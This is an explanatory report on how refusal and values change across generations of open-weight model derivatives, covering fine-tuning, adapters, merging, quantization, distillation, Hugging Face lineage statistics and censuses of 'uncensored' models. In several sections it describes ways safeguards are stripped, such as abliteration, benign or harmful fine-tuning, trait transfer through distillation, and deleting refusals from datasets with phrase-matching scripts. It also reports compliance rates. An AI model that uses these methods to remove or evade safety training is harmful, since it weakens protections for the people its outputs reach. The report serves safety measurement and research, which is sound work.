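# How refusal and values change across generations of open-weight model derivatives

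## How an open-weight model acquires descendants, and what safety behavior they can inherit

A large language model is a program that produces text by passing its input through a very large set of learned numbers, called weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific assessment with more than 100 expert contributors, defines weights as the parameters that represent the strength of the connections in a neural network, and an open-weight model as one whose weights the public can download. Anyone who downloads them can run the model on a private machine, change the weights and publish the new version, which other people can then use as a starting point.

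The original release is the version that the developer published. A derivative is any model made from another model's weights or outputs. Each step from parent to child is a generation, and the chain or network of these steps is a lineage. (Llama 3, which Meta released after Llama 2, is a new version rather than a new generation in this sense.) Developers usually train the original release to decline some requests. People who make derivatives don't have to preserve that training, and how much of it survives is an empirical question.

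### How a model comes to refuse

Developers build a language model in stages. In pre-training, they show the model a vast body of text and adjust its weights over weeks or months until it predicts well what comes next. The resulting pretrained model, or base model, contains a great deal of information but does not reliably answer questions, let alone decline them. Developers train these behaviors in post-training. They fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a smaller and more specific set of examples, and often add reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards outputs people prefer and penalizes those they don't.

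Safety training uses the same tools. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual method, in which the developer fine-tunes the model on pairs of harmful queries and refusal answers. This produces a tendency to refuse that is spread through the weights. The file contains no list of forbidden topics that a later developer could inspect or copy. Companies that run a model on their own computers can also put filters around it, but *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) notes that anyone who holds the weights can trivially disable them. The only protection that reliably reaches the next developer is therefore in the model itself.

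Refusing harmful requests is only part of a model's safety behavior. Researchers measure it by sending the model a set of harmful requests and counting the share it declines (the refusal rate) or answers (the compliance rate). Over-refusal, which means declining harmless requests, has to be measured separately. Xue and colleagues trace over-refusal to the training that teaches models to refuse harmful requests. The model learns to react to cues that accompany refusals in the training data, and some of those cues also appear in harmless requests. For example, the word "kill" can appear in a question about stopping a stalled computer process as well as in one about murder. A derivative that refuses less than its parent may therefore be answering more harmful requests, more harmless ones, or both, and a test that contains only harmful requests can't show which. *There Is More to Refusal in Large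 Language Models* (2026) lists other requests that models decline, including incomplete requests, requests beyond the model's abilities, and requests for professional advice.

Counting refusals can miss trained values, such as political positions, because a model can answer every question about a government's record and slant every answer. A model can also refuse lawful political questions. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) separates political refusals from ordinary ones by pairing 58 political requests with non-political harmful instructions of similar severity, so that a difference in refusal is less likely to reflect how harmful the requests are. Political and general refusals can change separately, up to a point. In *Refusal Steering* (2025), researchers altered a model's internal activations and got it to refuse up to 72% of prompts about world politics with a modest rise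 in refusals of general prompts. When they pushed for 100%, it refused most of the general prompts as well.

Original releases also differ in their safety behavior. On the test requests in *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), compliance ranged from 8% for Llama-3.1-8B to 38% for Qwen3-32B in its reasoning mode. A compliance rate of 35% on those requests would be a small change for a derivative of the Qwen model but a large one for a derivative of the Llama model. Safety drift, the change in a derivative's safety behavior in either direction, therefore has to be measured against that derivative's own parent or original release.

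### Five ways to make a derivative

Most public derivatives are hosted on hubs, websites where people upload and download models. Hugging Face runs the best-known hub, and its *Model Cards* documentation recognizes four relations between a child model and its parent: fine-tune, adapter, merge and quantized version. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) uses a similar definition, counting a model as derived if it takes another model's weights and adds training, quantization or merging, but not if it only shares an architecture or code. Neither scheme covers distillation, the fifth method, because it need not take any weights, though it can also pass on behavior.

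Fine-tuning starts with the parent's complete weights, θ, and continues training them on new examples. The child's weights are then θ + Δθ, and researchers call the change Δθ a task vector. The child begins as an exact copy of the parent, including its refusals. Ordinary fine-tuning then adjusts the weights to make the answers in the new data more probable. If the data contain no harmful requests, this training neither rewards nor penalizes how the model responds to such requests, so the old refusals survive only to the extent that Δθ doesn't alter them.

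A low-rank adaptation (LoRA) adapter takes fewer resources to make than a fully fine-tuned model. The maker leaves the parent's weights frozen and trains a small file of changes to add to them. *Model Publishing & Model Cards* (2026), a course page, recommends that beginners publish this file alone and name the exact parent and revision. The user then supplies the parent, so the combined model's refusals depend on both the parent and the adapter. The maker can also merge the adapter into the parent's weights and upload the result, which looks like any other full model.

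Merging combines the weights of two or more parent models without further training, most simply by averaging them. When one parent refuses harmful requests and another does not, the merging recipe alone does not determine which behavior will prevail in the merged model.

Quantization stores the same weights at lower precision, for instance in 4 bits each instead of 16, so the child inherits all of its parent's weights in rounded form. Hugging Face encourages makers to upload such versions for users with limited computing power. The effect on refusals is often small. *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (2026) reports that after compression with AWQ, a common method, the share of safe answers fell from 83.3% to 80.6% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and rose from 92.9% to 93.7% for Gemma-7B-Instruct. Both changes are smaller than one standard deviation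 of the measurements. Another method, SmoothQuant, broke the Gemma model rather than making it unsafe, with 99.8% of its output invalid. The effect also depends on the format. *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (2026) cites work by Kadadekar in which some compressed builds changed refusal rates by up to 57 percentage points, while no build in the 4-bit format Q4_K_M changed them by more than 3.

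Distillation trains a "student" model on the outputs of a "teacher". *Training Leaves Traces* (2026) scores pairs of models for shared ancestry by comparing their parameters. Quantized models and models with LoRA adapters scored at least 0.996 against their parents, and fine-tuned or pruned models scored at least 0.855. But distilled students scored about 0.002 against their teachers, even though distillation had made their answers agree more often with the teacher's.

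Dispositions can pass from teacher to student through distillation. *Imprinting* (2026) compares the effects of distilling each of three student models from an ordinary teacher, a harm-avoiding variant and a harm-accepting variant. Students of the harm-avoiding teacher were more averse to harm than students of the ordinary teacher, and students of the harm-accepting teacher were less averse. *Subliminal Learning*, the researchers' own summary of their work, reports that a teacher with a trait, such as a preference for owls, passed it on through data that had no visible connection with the trait. This happened only when teacher and student shared the same base model, so ancestry can matter even when the student receives no weights from the teacher. *Nature* has since published the work, according to Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026).

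### An invented lineage

Suppose a company releases Heron, a chat model it has trained and tested to decline harmful requests. A university group in Porto fine-tunes Heron on fifty thousand everyday questions and answers in Portuguese and publishes Heron-PT. The group checks the model's Portuguese but does not repeat the company's safety tests. A hobbyist who wants a better storyteller merges Heron-PT with Heron-Tales, another fine-tune of Heron, whose maker had deleted every refusal from the training stories because they spoiled the dialogue. A small software firm likes how fluently the merged model writes, trains a LoRA adapter for it on customer-service transcripts, adds the adapter to the model's weights and uploads the result. Finally, a volunteer quantizes the firm's model to 4 bits so it runs on a laptop.

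The laptop user now has a fourth-generation descendant of Heron. If it answers a request that Heron would have declined, the cause may be the Portuguese data, the stories, the proportions of the merge, the transcripts, the rounding, or several of these. Only the maker of Heron-Tales considered refusals, and did so with dialogue in mind.

None of these people needed to know what the others had done. An uploader can name a model's parent in the metadata, or several parents for a merge, and the hub builds its family links from these entries. But Hugging Face's *Building a model card* says that model cards, the files that hold this information, "are not a requirement when publishing models". If the hobbyist left the entry blank, the declared links from the model on the laptop back to Heron break at the merge. The firm's behavior is also ordinary. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) observes that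 organizations may reuse public fine-tunes without repeating the original alignment work. Casper and colleagues add that open models are more likely than closed ones to result from many stages of modification and redistribution, often across jurisdictions, which makes it harder to establish who is accountable for a harm. Heron's developer could not repair all the descendants either, since it cannot recall copies or make their owners install an update.

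### Harmless data, weaker refusals

The Porto group's step looks like the safest in the story, and researchers examined it first. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned Llama-2-7b-Chat, an open-weight model with safety training, on data sets that ordinary makers use. These were Alpaca and Dolly, which contain general instructions and answers, and LLaVA-Instruct, which teaches a model to discuss images. The researchers used the officially recommended settings and made one pass through each data set. Before and after fine-tuning, they sent the model 330 harmful requests, 30 in each of 11 categories taken from Meta's and OpenAI's usage policies. GPT-4 rated each reply for harm from 1 to 5, and the harmfulness rate is the share of replies rated 5.

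| Model | Training data | Harmfulness rate before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | LLaVA-Instruct | 0% | 18.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |

For Llama and Alpaca, fully harmful replies rose from one to about 53. (GPT-3.5 Turbo is a closed model, which the researchers trained through OpenAI's fine-tuning service.) Training the same Llama model on 100 deliberately harmful examples did more damage, raising the rate to 80%. Larger learning rates and smaller batches generally increased the damage from harmless data. The researchers offered two possible explanations, that the model forgets its earlier safety training or that training for helpfulness conflicts with harmlessness, but the experiment does not distinguish between them. They gave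 the hypothetical example of a school chatbot whose maker relies on the original alignment and never notices that it has been lost.

The effect persists in models newer than Llama 2. *SafeTune* (2026) cites replications across open-weight families and with LoRA. In *RefusalGuard* (2026), Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct refused only about 61% to 66% of harmful requests after fine-tuning on OpenOrca, a general instruction dataset. *DataShield* (2026) found that harmful and harmless prompts stayed clearly separable in a model's internal activations after harmless fine-tuning, while a measure of its tendency to comply rose considerably. This suggests that the model still distinguishes between the two kinds of prompt, but that the distinction affects its behavior less. All such scores warrant some caution, because fine-tuning can also damage a model's ability to answer at all. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned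 LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) shows incoherent replies for which a safety verdict means little.

### From one generation to many

Qi and colleagues measured a single step in 2023, a harmless fine-tune, and their result does not establish the effect of a merge or a 4-bit build. Understanding a lineage like Heron's first requires knowing how much each of the five operations changes safety behavior at each step, and in which direction.

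Whether the changes accumulate is a separate question. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) asserts that the gap between the model that was evaluated and the models in use "widens with each generation of derivatives", but the evidence it cites for this concerns how cheaply someone can strip the safety training from a released model. Losses might add up, or they might level off once the weakest refusals are gone, or a later maker might train refusals back in. Qi and colleagues found that more passes over the Alpaca dataset did not necessarily raise the harmfulness rate further, but one maker training for longer is weak evidence about four makers training on different data.

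A remaining question is whether selection on model hubs could make the population of derivatives more compliant over generations, even if the typical derivative barely differs from its parent. Users may prefer to download derivatives that refuse less, and developers may prefer to build on them. Later generations would then descend disproportionately from permissive parents.

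## What the records of model hubs show about family trees

The length of a lineage partly determines how far changes in safety behavior could accumulate. The largest study of lineage length, *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025), covers every model that was public on Hugging Face in 2025. It drew family trees for 1.86 million models using their metadata (the short structured description that the hub stores for each model) and the text of their model cards. The study did not test how any of the models behave.

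### From tags to trees

A metadata record gives a model's name, task, license and tags. If the uploader declares that the model is a fine-tune, one tag begins with "base_model:finetune:" and ends with the parent's name. Laufer and colleagues drew an arrow from each declared parent to its fine-tunes, adapters, merges and quantized versions. IBM's Granite 3.1, for example, heads a tree of 147 models. It has eighteen children: five fine-tunes and thirteen quantized versions. Only two of the eighteen, both fine-tunes, have children of their own, but the researchers count five generations in the tree.

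To study inheritance, the researchers kept only the fine-tuning links, because adapters and quantized versions are much less likely to have descendants, and merges have several parents, which turns the tree into a network. Leaving out the other links hides much of a mixed lineage. In the invented Heron family, Heron-PT and Heron-Tales would each appear one step below Heron, but the merge that joined them would have no recorded parents, and the 4-bit copy on the laptop would not appear at all.

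### Wide families, mostly short chains

Laufer and colleagues counted how often certain small family structures occur among the fine-tuning links. Three of these structures are simple lines of descent.

| Models in the chain | Parent-to-child steps | Chains recorded | As a share of fine-tunes with a declared parent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 191,072 | 100% |
| 3 | 2 | 40,922 | 21.4% |
| 4 | 3 | 10,965 | 5.7% |

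The rows overlap because every four-model chain contains shorter ones. Each model in a tree has at most one parent, so only one chain of a given length can end in it, and the counts also give the number of fine-tunes with a recorded parent, grandparent and great-grandparent. Nearly four in five recorded fine-tunes are one step from a model that declares no fine-tuning parent. A safety test that compares a derivative with its immediate parent covers the most common case in these records, but it leaves out the earlier history of about 41,000 models that are at least two fine-tunes deep.

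Some of these steps may be the developer's own work. If a company lists its pretrained model as the parent of its instruction-tuned version, the company's safety training counts as a generation in the record. A hobbyist's fine-tune of the instruction-tuned model would then be the third model in the chain, although only one step came after the original release.

Some recorded lines run to nearly 40 generations, far more than the table suggests. For that measurement the researchers added merges back in and followed only the first parent listed for each, so these lines may not consist of fine-tunes alone. Such depth is unusual. In most large families, many models descend directly from one source. One possible reason is that interest in a model fades quickly. Hugging Face (2026), in its spring report on open models, put the average period of engagement with a model at about six weeks, which leaves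 little time for many makers to build on one another's work in turn.

The families are also wide. Laufer and colleagues count 119.8 million pairs of siblings, meaning fine-tunes of the same parent, which works out to about 1,250 siblings per recorded fine-tune on average. Popular parents dominate this average because a model with 500 children contributes 124,750 pairs, while one with five contributes ten. A weakness that models inherit directly from a popular release could therefore reach many more recorded models than one that emerges only after several generations.

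### Siblings resemble each other more than their parent

Laufer and colleagues treat metadata as a rough analogue of DNA and ask how much of it relatives share. They first list the terms that appear most often across all the records, counting both single words and pairs of adjacent words. Each model then becomes a list of numbers, v, with one entry per term. The entry is the number of times the term occurs in that model's record, multiplied by the inverse of the fraction of all records that contain it. This weighting is called TF-IDF (term frequency–inverse document frequency). A tag for a common license counts for little, while a tag for a rarely used dataset counts for a lot. The similarity of two models i and j is the cosine of the angle between their lists:

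similarity(i, j) = (vᵢ · vⱼ) / (‖vᵢ‖ ‖vⱼ‖)

The result is 1 when the weighted terms occur in the same proportions and 0 when the records share no terms.

There are too many pairs of relatives to compare them all, so the researchers sampled. To sample siblings, for instance, they weighted each parent by the number of sibling pairs among its children. They repeated this for every possible family structure of two, three or four models and compared the results with random pairs of models.

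Related models resembled each other much more than random pairs did, and similarity fell as the number of generations between two models grew. But siblings were more similar to each other than to their parent. If each maker changed the metadata at random, siblings would be less similar to each other than to their parent, because they would differ from each other by both makers' changes and from the parent by only one maker's.

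The records of two children can be more similar to each other than to their parent's if their makers, without coordinating, make some of the same changes. Suppose a parent's record has four terms of equal weight. Each of two children drops the same term, adds the name of the same training library and adds one term of its own. Each child now has five terms, three of which it shares with the parent, for a similarity of 3/√20, or about 0.67. The two children share four terms with each other, for a similarity of 4/5, or 0.80.

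Laufer and colleagues take the result to mean that changes are frequent and directed. The software that makers use could produce much of this effect. Siblings also share a tag naming their parent, which the parent's record lacks, and the researchers do not describe removing it. They found the same general pattern in the text of model cards, but makers who use the same training tools often publish cards with the same automatically generated passages. A common direction in the records is therefore weak evidence that users select for particular traits, and even weaker evidence that fine-tunes of one parent behave alike. Heron-PT and Heron-Tales could have almost identical records even though only one of their makers deleted refusals from the training data.

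### Licenses loosen and documentation shrinks

Individual traits show more clearly what changes. For a trait that can have several values, such as a model's languages, the researchers define the rate of change between parent and child as the fraction of all the values listed for either model that only one of them has. If a parent lists languages A, B and C and its child lists B, C and D, two of the four languages appear in only one model, so the rate is one half. A model has only one license, so the rate for licenses is the proportion of children whose license differs from their parent's.

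That proportion was 14.98% of 320,065 inheritances, or about 48,000 cases. The total exceeds the number of fine-tuning links, so it evidently includes other kinds of derivative. To test whether the changes had a direction, the researchers noted which way makers switched more often between each pair of the 20 most common licenses. They then searched for the ordering of licenses that best fitted these directions. It agreed with 132 of the 140 directions (94%) and with 84% of individual changes. An ordering chosen to fit the data would agree with more than half of the directions even if the changes were random, but it would be unlikely to come close to 94%.

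Restrictive licenses, including several that Meta and Google wrote for their own models, cluster at the start of this order, and more permissive ones are more common toward the end. Google's Gemma license, for example, requires anyone who passes on a derivative to include the agreement, and it prohibits certain uses, such as generating pornography. When makers of derivatives replace this license, they most often choose Apache 2.0 or MIT, which have no such conditions. But the Llama 3.3 license comes after MIT, and a non-commercial license is among the last eight.

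Some of these changes may break the parent's terms. Laufer and colleagues suggest that the pull toward openness outweighs makers' fear of legal enforcement, but the records would look the same if many makers filled in the license field without reading the parent's terms. Either way, use restrictions that a developer writes into a license can disappear from a derivative's page within one generation. The license also doesn't indicate whether a model refuses harmful requests, since a derivative under the MIT license may refuse all of them and one that still carries the Gemma license may refuse none.

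Model cards also tend to get shorter from parent to child. About two thirds of all models have a card, with a median length of 238 words. Where both parent and child have one, the parent's is roughly twice as long on average, a difference of about 5,000 characters. About 30% of derivatives have cards that contain the phrase "automatically generated" or "generated automatically". The average covers parent-child pairs, so a well-documented release with hundreds of children counts hundreds of times, and cards don't necessarily halve again at each later step. A short card may also link to a longer one upstream. The researchers measured length and wording rather than content, so they can't say how many makers repeated a safety test or reported its result. But a shorter card has less room for information the next maker would need, such as what the training data contained.

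Derivatives also tend to list fewer languages than their parents, with English replacing the others. Safety results in one language may not hold in another, so someone who builds on a derivative that lists only English may not know how it handles requests in the other languages its ancestor supported. The stated task changes in 23% of cases. These trees contain image, speech and classification models as well as chat models, and the model with the most children, FLUX.1-dev, generates images. Counts for the whole hub therefore include many models to which refusal in conversation does not apply.

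### Weighting the trees by downloads

The counts above give an unused model the same weight as one with millions of users. *Economies of Open Intelligence* measures downloads instead, using Hugging Face's internal logs from June 2020 to August 2025. It counts at most one download per user per day to reduce the influence of automated systems that fetch the same file repeatedly.

They took the 200 most downloaded models in each of 265 weeks, which gave 2,875 different models that accounted for 49.6% of all downloads. Trained annotators supplemented the tags by reading model cards, papers and code repositories to determine whether each model derived from another and how. About 7% of downloads went to models with two or more rounds of derivation. In the first round, supervised fine-tuning accounted for 21% of downloads, continued pre-training for 16% and quantization for 4%.

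The 7% is a rough figure. The breakdown for the second round is 7% for further pre-training, 5% for parameter-efficient methods such as LoRA and 4% for fine-tuning. These add up to 16%, so either some models carry several labels or the 7% total counts something narrower. The total also can't be compared directly with the 21% of recorded fine-tunes that have a grandparent, because it is a share of all downloads in the sample, including downloads of models with no parent. Fine-tunes with a recorded grandparent make up about 2.2% of all 1.86 million models. Together, the two studies suggest that multi-generation models are a minority on the hub but that people do use them. Neither gives a figure for chat models alone, and text generation accounts for only about a fifth of downloads in the annotated sample. That sample also omits the less popular half of downloads, where many small derivatives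 would be.

Download data better show which operations matter in practice. Quantized models rose from 1.1% of downloads in 2023 to 12.2% in 2025, while merged models fell from 3.8% to 1.3%. Three accounts that mostly repackage other people's models (lmstudio-community, comfy and mlx-community) received over 22% of downloads of models created in the year to August 2025. Many users therefore get a model from an intermediary rather than its developer, and the last change made to it is often to its format or precision.

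Documentation also thins in these data, though over time rather than from parent to child. Models with disclosed and available training data accounted for 79.3% of downloads up to 2022 but about 39% in 2025. Annotators judged derivatives only on the data used in the derivation, so a fine-tune of a fully documented parent counted as undisclosed if its maker described no data. Part of the decline reflects the arrival of new kinds of models, and the analysis does not separate this from a change in makers' habits.

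The share of downloads under open-use licenses fell by about a tenth in 2025, and the share with no documented license grew. This is compatible with the drift in licenses that Laufer and colleagues found, because people who adapt models can loosen the terms while developers release new models under stricter ones.

### Larger counts in 2026

The hub has grown since both studies. In late October 2026, Hugging Face's *Models* page listed 3,192,960 models, about 70% more than Laufer and colleagues had analyzed. One of the largest families on the hub is Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba. In March, Hugging Face counted more than 113,000 Qwen derivatives, or more than 200,000 including every model tagged Qwen. Constellation Research, a technology analysis firm, quotes a later Hugging Face report that puts the number at 151,448, with 180 to 210 new derivatives appearing each day in the first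 seven months of the year. Fortune (2026) dates that report to August 14 and says Alibaba claims more than 300,000.

The counts differ mostly because they define derivatives differently. The two narrower Hugging Face counts are consistent with each other, since 180 to 210 new models a day would add roughly 38,000 to 45,000 in seven months. Alibaba's figure is twice as high, and the company's statement, as Fortune reports it, does not define "derivative". None of these totals separates first-generation derivatives from later ones, so they are evidence that families have grown larger, but not that they span more generations.

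The August report also ranks Unsloth, a community account, as the third-largest source of derivatives, after Qwen and Google. Unsloth publishes other developers' models as quantized copies and as builds ready for fine-tuning. If a maker fine-tunes Unsloth's copy of a Qwen model and declares the source correctly, the new model is recorded as two generations from Alibaba's release. The same training on Alibaba's own file would produce a model one generation away. The number of recorded generations is therefore a poor guide to how much training a model has had since the original release.

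Most of these models have few users. Wallstreetcn's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”*, a Chinese news account of the August report, states that 85.6% of models have fewer than 200 lifetime downloads and that 1.5% of models receive 99.2% of downloads. Hugging Face's spring report put the share of models below 200 downloads at about half, possibly because the two reports count downloads differently. The spring report also attributes 49.6% of all downloads to the 200 most downloaded models. *Economies of Open Intelligence* attributes that percentage to the 2,875 models in its annotated sample, so downloads are probably less concentrated than the spring report suggests. Even so, a safety problem in one popular derivative could affect more people than the same problem in thousands of obscure ones.

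### Undeclared parents and untested behavior

All the counts based on tags depend on what uploaders declare, and *modelDNA* (2026), which presents a tool for checking ancestry, points out that nobody verifies the entries. It cites an earlier study by Horwitz and colleagues in which more than 60% of models on the hub had no documented parent. Some of those models are originals with no parent to declare, so the figure is an upper limit on the share with an undeclared parent. Researchers can identify some undeclared parents from the models' weights.

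Missing parent declarations affect deep lineages most. If uploaders declared 70% of true parents, independently of one another, the records would show 70% of single steps but only 34% of three-step chains, since all three links must be present (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7). One omission in the middle of a chain also makes a late descendant look like the founder of a new family. The true share of deep lineages is therefore probably higher than the table of chains suggests, unless makers of later generations are unusually careful about naming parents. Models that were never on a public hub, such as a company's internal fine-tunes, are missing from the records.

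Uploaders can name a model's parent, but no tag records how often the model refuses harmful requests, so even a complete family tree would not show this. Some makers say in a model's name or description that they have removed its refusals, so researchers can at least count the derivatives labeled this way.

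## Censuses of uncensored models and their descendants

Three studies have counted the uncensored models on Hugging Face, and their totals range from 8,608 to about 12,200. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) examined 17,104 models and labeled 11,598 uncensored. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) counted 8,608 repositories, which usually hold one model each. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), a company report from 10a Labs, counted 3,471 originals, 8,164 compressed copies and 547 merges. All three studies searched the same hub, so many models probably appear in more than one count, and the totals should not be added together.

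| Census | Period covered | How the researchers found models | What they counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | To July 2025 | Search terms, names of mainstream models, a directory site and the models behind web applications | Models that a classifier judged to lack proper safeguards |
| Sokhansanj | To September 2025 | Search terms, followed by a filter for models that generate text | Every text model whose record matched a term |
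| 10a Labs | January 2024 to March 2026 | 55 search terms and full crawls of 15 prolific producers | Models whose makers intentionally removed safety behavior, with copies and merges |

Sokhansanj's search terms include "uncensored" and "unsafe", but also "unlock" and "roleplay", so he would count a storytelling model that refuses every harmful request if its model card mentioned roleplay. 10a Labs used a stricter definition and had GPT-5 sort 17,727 candidates. GPT-5 rejected about 30% of them as irrelevant, but the company did not check its judgments against human ones or estimate how many models it missed. GPT-5 also had to infer each maker's intention from the metadata, which for 21% of the originals did not show how the maker had removed the refusals.

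A keyword search also misses descendants that nobody has labeled. In the invented Heron family, it might find Heron-Tales, whose card would probably mention roleplay, but it would probably miss the customer-service model that a firm built two generations later. Lin and colleagues designed their method for such cases.

### Inferring a model's status from its relatives

Lin and colleagues could not test every language model on Hugging Face. The site hosted about 700,000 in June 2024, and they estimated that each would take at least ten minutes to install, or more than 13 years in total on a single machine. They therefore tried to infer whether each model was uncensored from its parents and training data. In one of their examples, the description of a Mistral fine-tune does not mention safeguards, but its metadata lists an uncensored parent and a training dataset known to contain harmful content,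 so the fine-tune is probably uncensored too.

To do this for thousands of models at once, they drew a graph of the 17,104 models and 1,309 associated datasets, with an arrow from each parent model or dataset to anything made from it. The arrows represent fine-tuning, merging, compression, re-uploading and other relationships, including abliteration, which edits a model's weights to suppress an internal feature associated with refusal, without retraining. Datasets can also have parents, since people combine them, filter them or generate them with a model.

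The researchers then used a language model to convert each item's description and declared ancestry into a list of 4,096 numbers, and added a marker for whether the item was a model or a dataset. A graph attention network, a neural network that learns from linked items, combined each item's list with those of its neighbors. For an item v, the calculation is

h′(v) = Σᵤ α(v,u) · W · h(u)

α(v,u) = exp(e(v,u)) / Σₖ exp(e(v,k))

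Here h(u) is the list for a neighbor u, W is a table of numbers learned in training, and e(v,u) is a learned score for how much u matters to v. The second line turns the scores into weights that sum to 1. If a model has two neighbors with scores of 2 and 0, their weights are about 0.88 and 0.12, so the first counts far more. A final step converts h′(v) into the probabilities that a model is censored or uncensored. Datasets have three categories: censored, toxic (containing harmful content) and "de-aligned" (stripped of refusals and similar material).

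Lin and colleagues repeatedly trained the network on four fifths of their labeled examples (1,218 uncensored models, 1,218 censored models and 171 datasets) and tested it on the rest. For models, it reached 98.85% precision (the share of its positive labels that were right) and 98.86% recall (the share of true cases it found). For datasets, it reached 92.50% precision and 90.62% recall. A keyword search of the metadata classified only 74% of the models correctly, and Llama-3.3-70B classified 85% correctly when prompted with each model's metadata.

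These scores measure agreement with what the models' makers wrote. The uncensored examples came from a directory of such models and from models tagged "uncensored", while the censored ones came from companies and other organizations whose descriptions mentioned safety training. The network was given the same descriptions, so it could have scored well partly by learning to tell organizations' releases from hobbyists'. The test contained few cases where this would give the wrong label, such as a hobbyist's ordinary fine-tune that still refuses. The wording of descriptions also led to some mistakes. For example, the network labeled Llama-3.2-1B uncensored because its description warns about unpredictable output, although Meta had trained the model for safety.

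The method also can't show that a model inherited its parent's behavior if the network labels the model uncensored because its parent is. Testing for inheritance requires running the models. Lin and colleagues ran 106 of them on 55 harmful requests and counted a reply as a refusal if it contained any of 227 common refusal phrases. The 84 models labeled uncensored answered 69% of the requests on average, and the 22 labeled censored answered 23%.

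The labels evidently reflect a real difference, but the "uncensored" models still declined nearly a third of the requests. They answered 89% of requests about malware but only 40% of those for adult content, although sexual material is among the most common purposes their makers advertise. The phrase count is a crude measure, since a reply that opens with an apology and then gives the harmful answer counts as a refusal. The researchers selected the 84 models by drawing 12 made by each of four methods and adding the parents of those models, so they are not a simple random sample of the 11,598.

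### Models that never had refusals to remove

Lin and colleagues define an uncensored model as one that lacks proper content filtering and ethical safeguards and can therefore produce harmful content. This definition includes models that were never modified to remove safeguards. The most downloaded model in their census, with almost 20 million downloads, is Mistral-7B-v0.1, a pretrained model published by Mistral itself. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that it has no moderation mechanisms. Their earliest uncensored models, dated March 2022, include GPT-J and GPT-Neo, which are also pretrained models.

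The researchers' broad definition is reasonable for a study of cybercrime. Someone who wants a model that answers harmful questions has no reason to care whether it once refused them, and the researchers note that sellers on criminal forums advertised services built on GPT-J. A study of descendants, however, needs to distinguish models that lost their refusals from models that never had any. A fine-tune of Mistral-7B-v0.1 that answers every harmful request may not have lost any refusals, because its parent was not trained to refuse.

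The choice of definition also changes how widely used uncensored models appear to be. The 11,598 models average 15,461 downloads each, or about 179 million in total. Seven releases by model developers (three from Mistral and four from the GPT-J and GPT-Neo series) account for about 73 million, or 40%. Sokhansanj counts 43 million downloads, but has no figures for about a tenth of his repositories. He notes that one ordinary chat model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, had 38 million. He also says the whole hub had more than two million models at the time, so the repositories he found make up about 0.4% of it.

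### How often the modified models comply

Sokhansanj tested 20 of the models he found, along with five unmodified ones. He had another model, DeepSeek R1, draft unsafe requests, then edited them into a set of 50 covering fraud, violence, discrimination, disinformation and breaches of European and Chinese rules. GPT-5 classified the replies. In a sample of 300, its labels for whether the model had complied matched his own 99.7% of the time.

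On average, the modified models complied fully or partly with 80.0% of the requests, and the unmodified ones with 19.2%. (10a Labs cites 74.1% for the modified models, from an earlier preprint.) One unmodified model, a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1, complied with 39%, and the other four averaged about 14%. When asked directly for harmful instructions, the unmodified models almost never complied, while the modified ones did more than 75% of the time. The gap was narrowest for requests involving bias. Only about 3% of the modified models' replies were errors or nonsense, so removing the refusals had not generally broken the models. Model size made no consistent difference.

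This is good evidence about models whose makers advertise that they have removed the safeguards, since 18 of the 20 have "abliterated" or "uncensored" in their names. Sokhansanj chose them to cover the main model families and favored larger and more recent releases, so the 80% may not hold for the rest of the 8,608, particularly those that matched only on "roleplay". The five unmodified models are also not the parents of all 20, so the study compares two groups rather than measuring how each derivative changed.

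Some of the 50 requests are harmful only under a particular country's rules, such as those for a poem praising Tibetan independence and a post questioning the Chinese Communist Party's role in the Cultural Revolution. Both are lawful to write in much of the world. The average combines the loss of political refusals like these with the loss of refusals to help with things like making methamphetamine, though the two are different.

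### How an uncensored model becomes an ancestor

Most of the models in these censuses are compressed copies of other models. 10a Labs found 2.4 compressed versions for each original, and about three quarters of the models that Lin and colleagues labeled uncensored were compressed versions. The headline totals are therefore much higher than the number of times someone has deliberately removed a model's refusals.

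Originals had an average of 2.4 copies each, but the number varied widely. One producer's 192 originals led to about 1,800 copies by other accounts, more than nine each. Without that producer, the average falls to about 1.9. A commercial AI service paid a developer to make an uncensored version of a Mistral model, and other accounts then published 73 compressed versions of it.

Most of these copies are quantized, and in Lin and colleagues' tests they complied about as often as the models they came from. Copying therefore adds a generation but seems to change refusals little.

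It is less clear how many people use the copies. Sokhansanj reports that quantized models make up 47.5% of repositories but receive only 10.1% of downloads. This is hard to reconcile with the 21.5% of all downloads he attributes to a single account, which 10a Labs identifies as the largest publisher of compressed copies. The 10.1% is probably too low, because he inferred each model's precision from incomplete tags and left out a third of the repositories.

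Merges pass on uncensored weights less predictably. Lin and colleagues identified 744 merges made from at least one uncensored model. SwallowMaid, a roleplay and storytelling model, combines six models, two of them uncensored, in three successive rounds of merging. In Sokhansanj's test, the most compliant model was a merge, and it complied more often than one of its parents.

An uncensored model can also have descendants that contain none of its weights, because people train other models on its output. Lin and colleagues found 55 toxic datasets that language models had generated, and the makers of 11 of these named an uncensored model as the source. A model trained on such a dataset can belong to a different family from the model that generated it.

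Other datasets leave out refusals rather than adding harmful content. The makers of 36 datasets said they took an existing collection of conversations and deleted those in which the model refused or moralized. Twelve of the datasets that the researchers classed as de-aligned used scripts that find such conversations by searching for stock phrases. The maker of Heron-Tales did much the same to her training stories. Another 53 datasets were made by merging datasets that others had already stripped of refusals.

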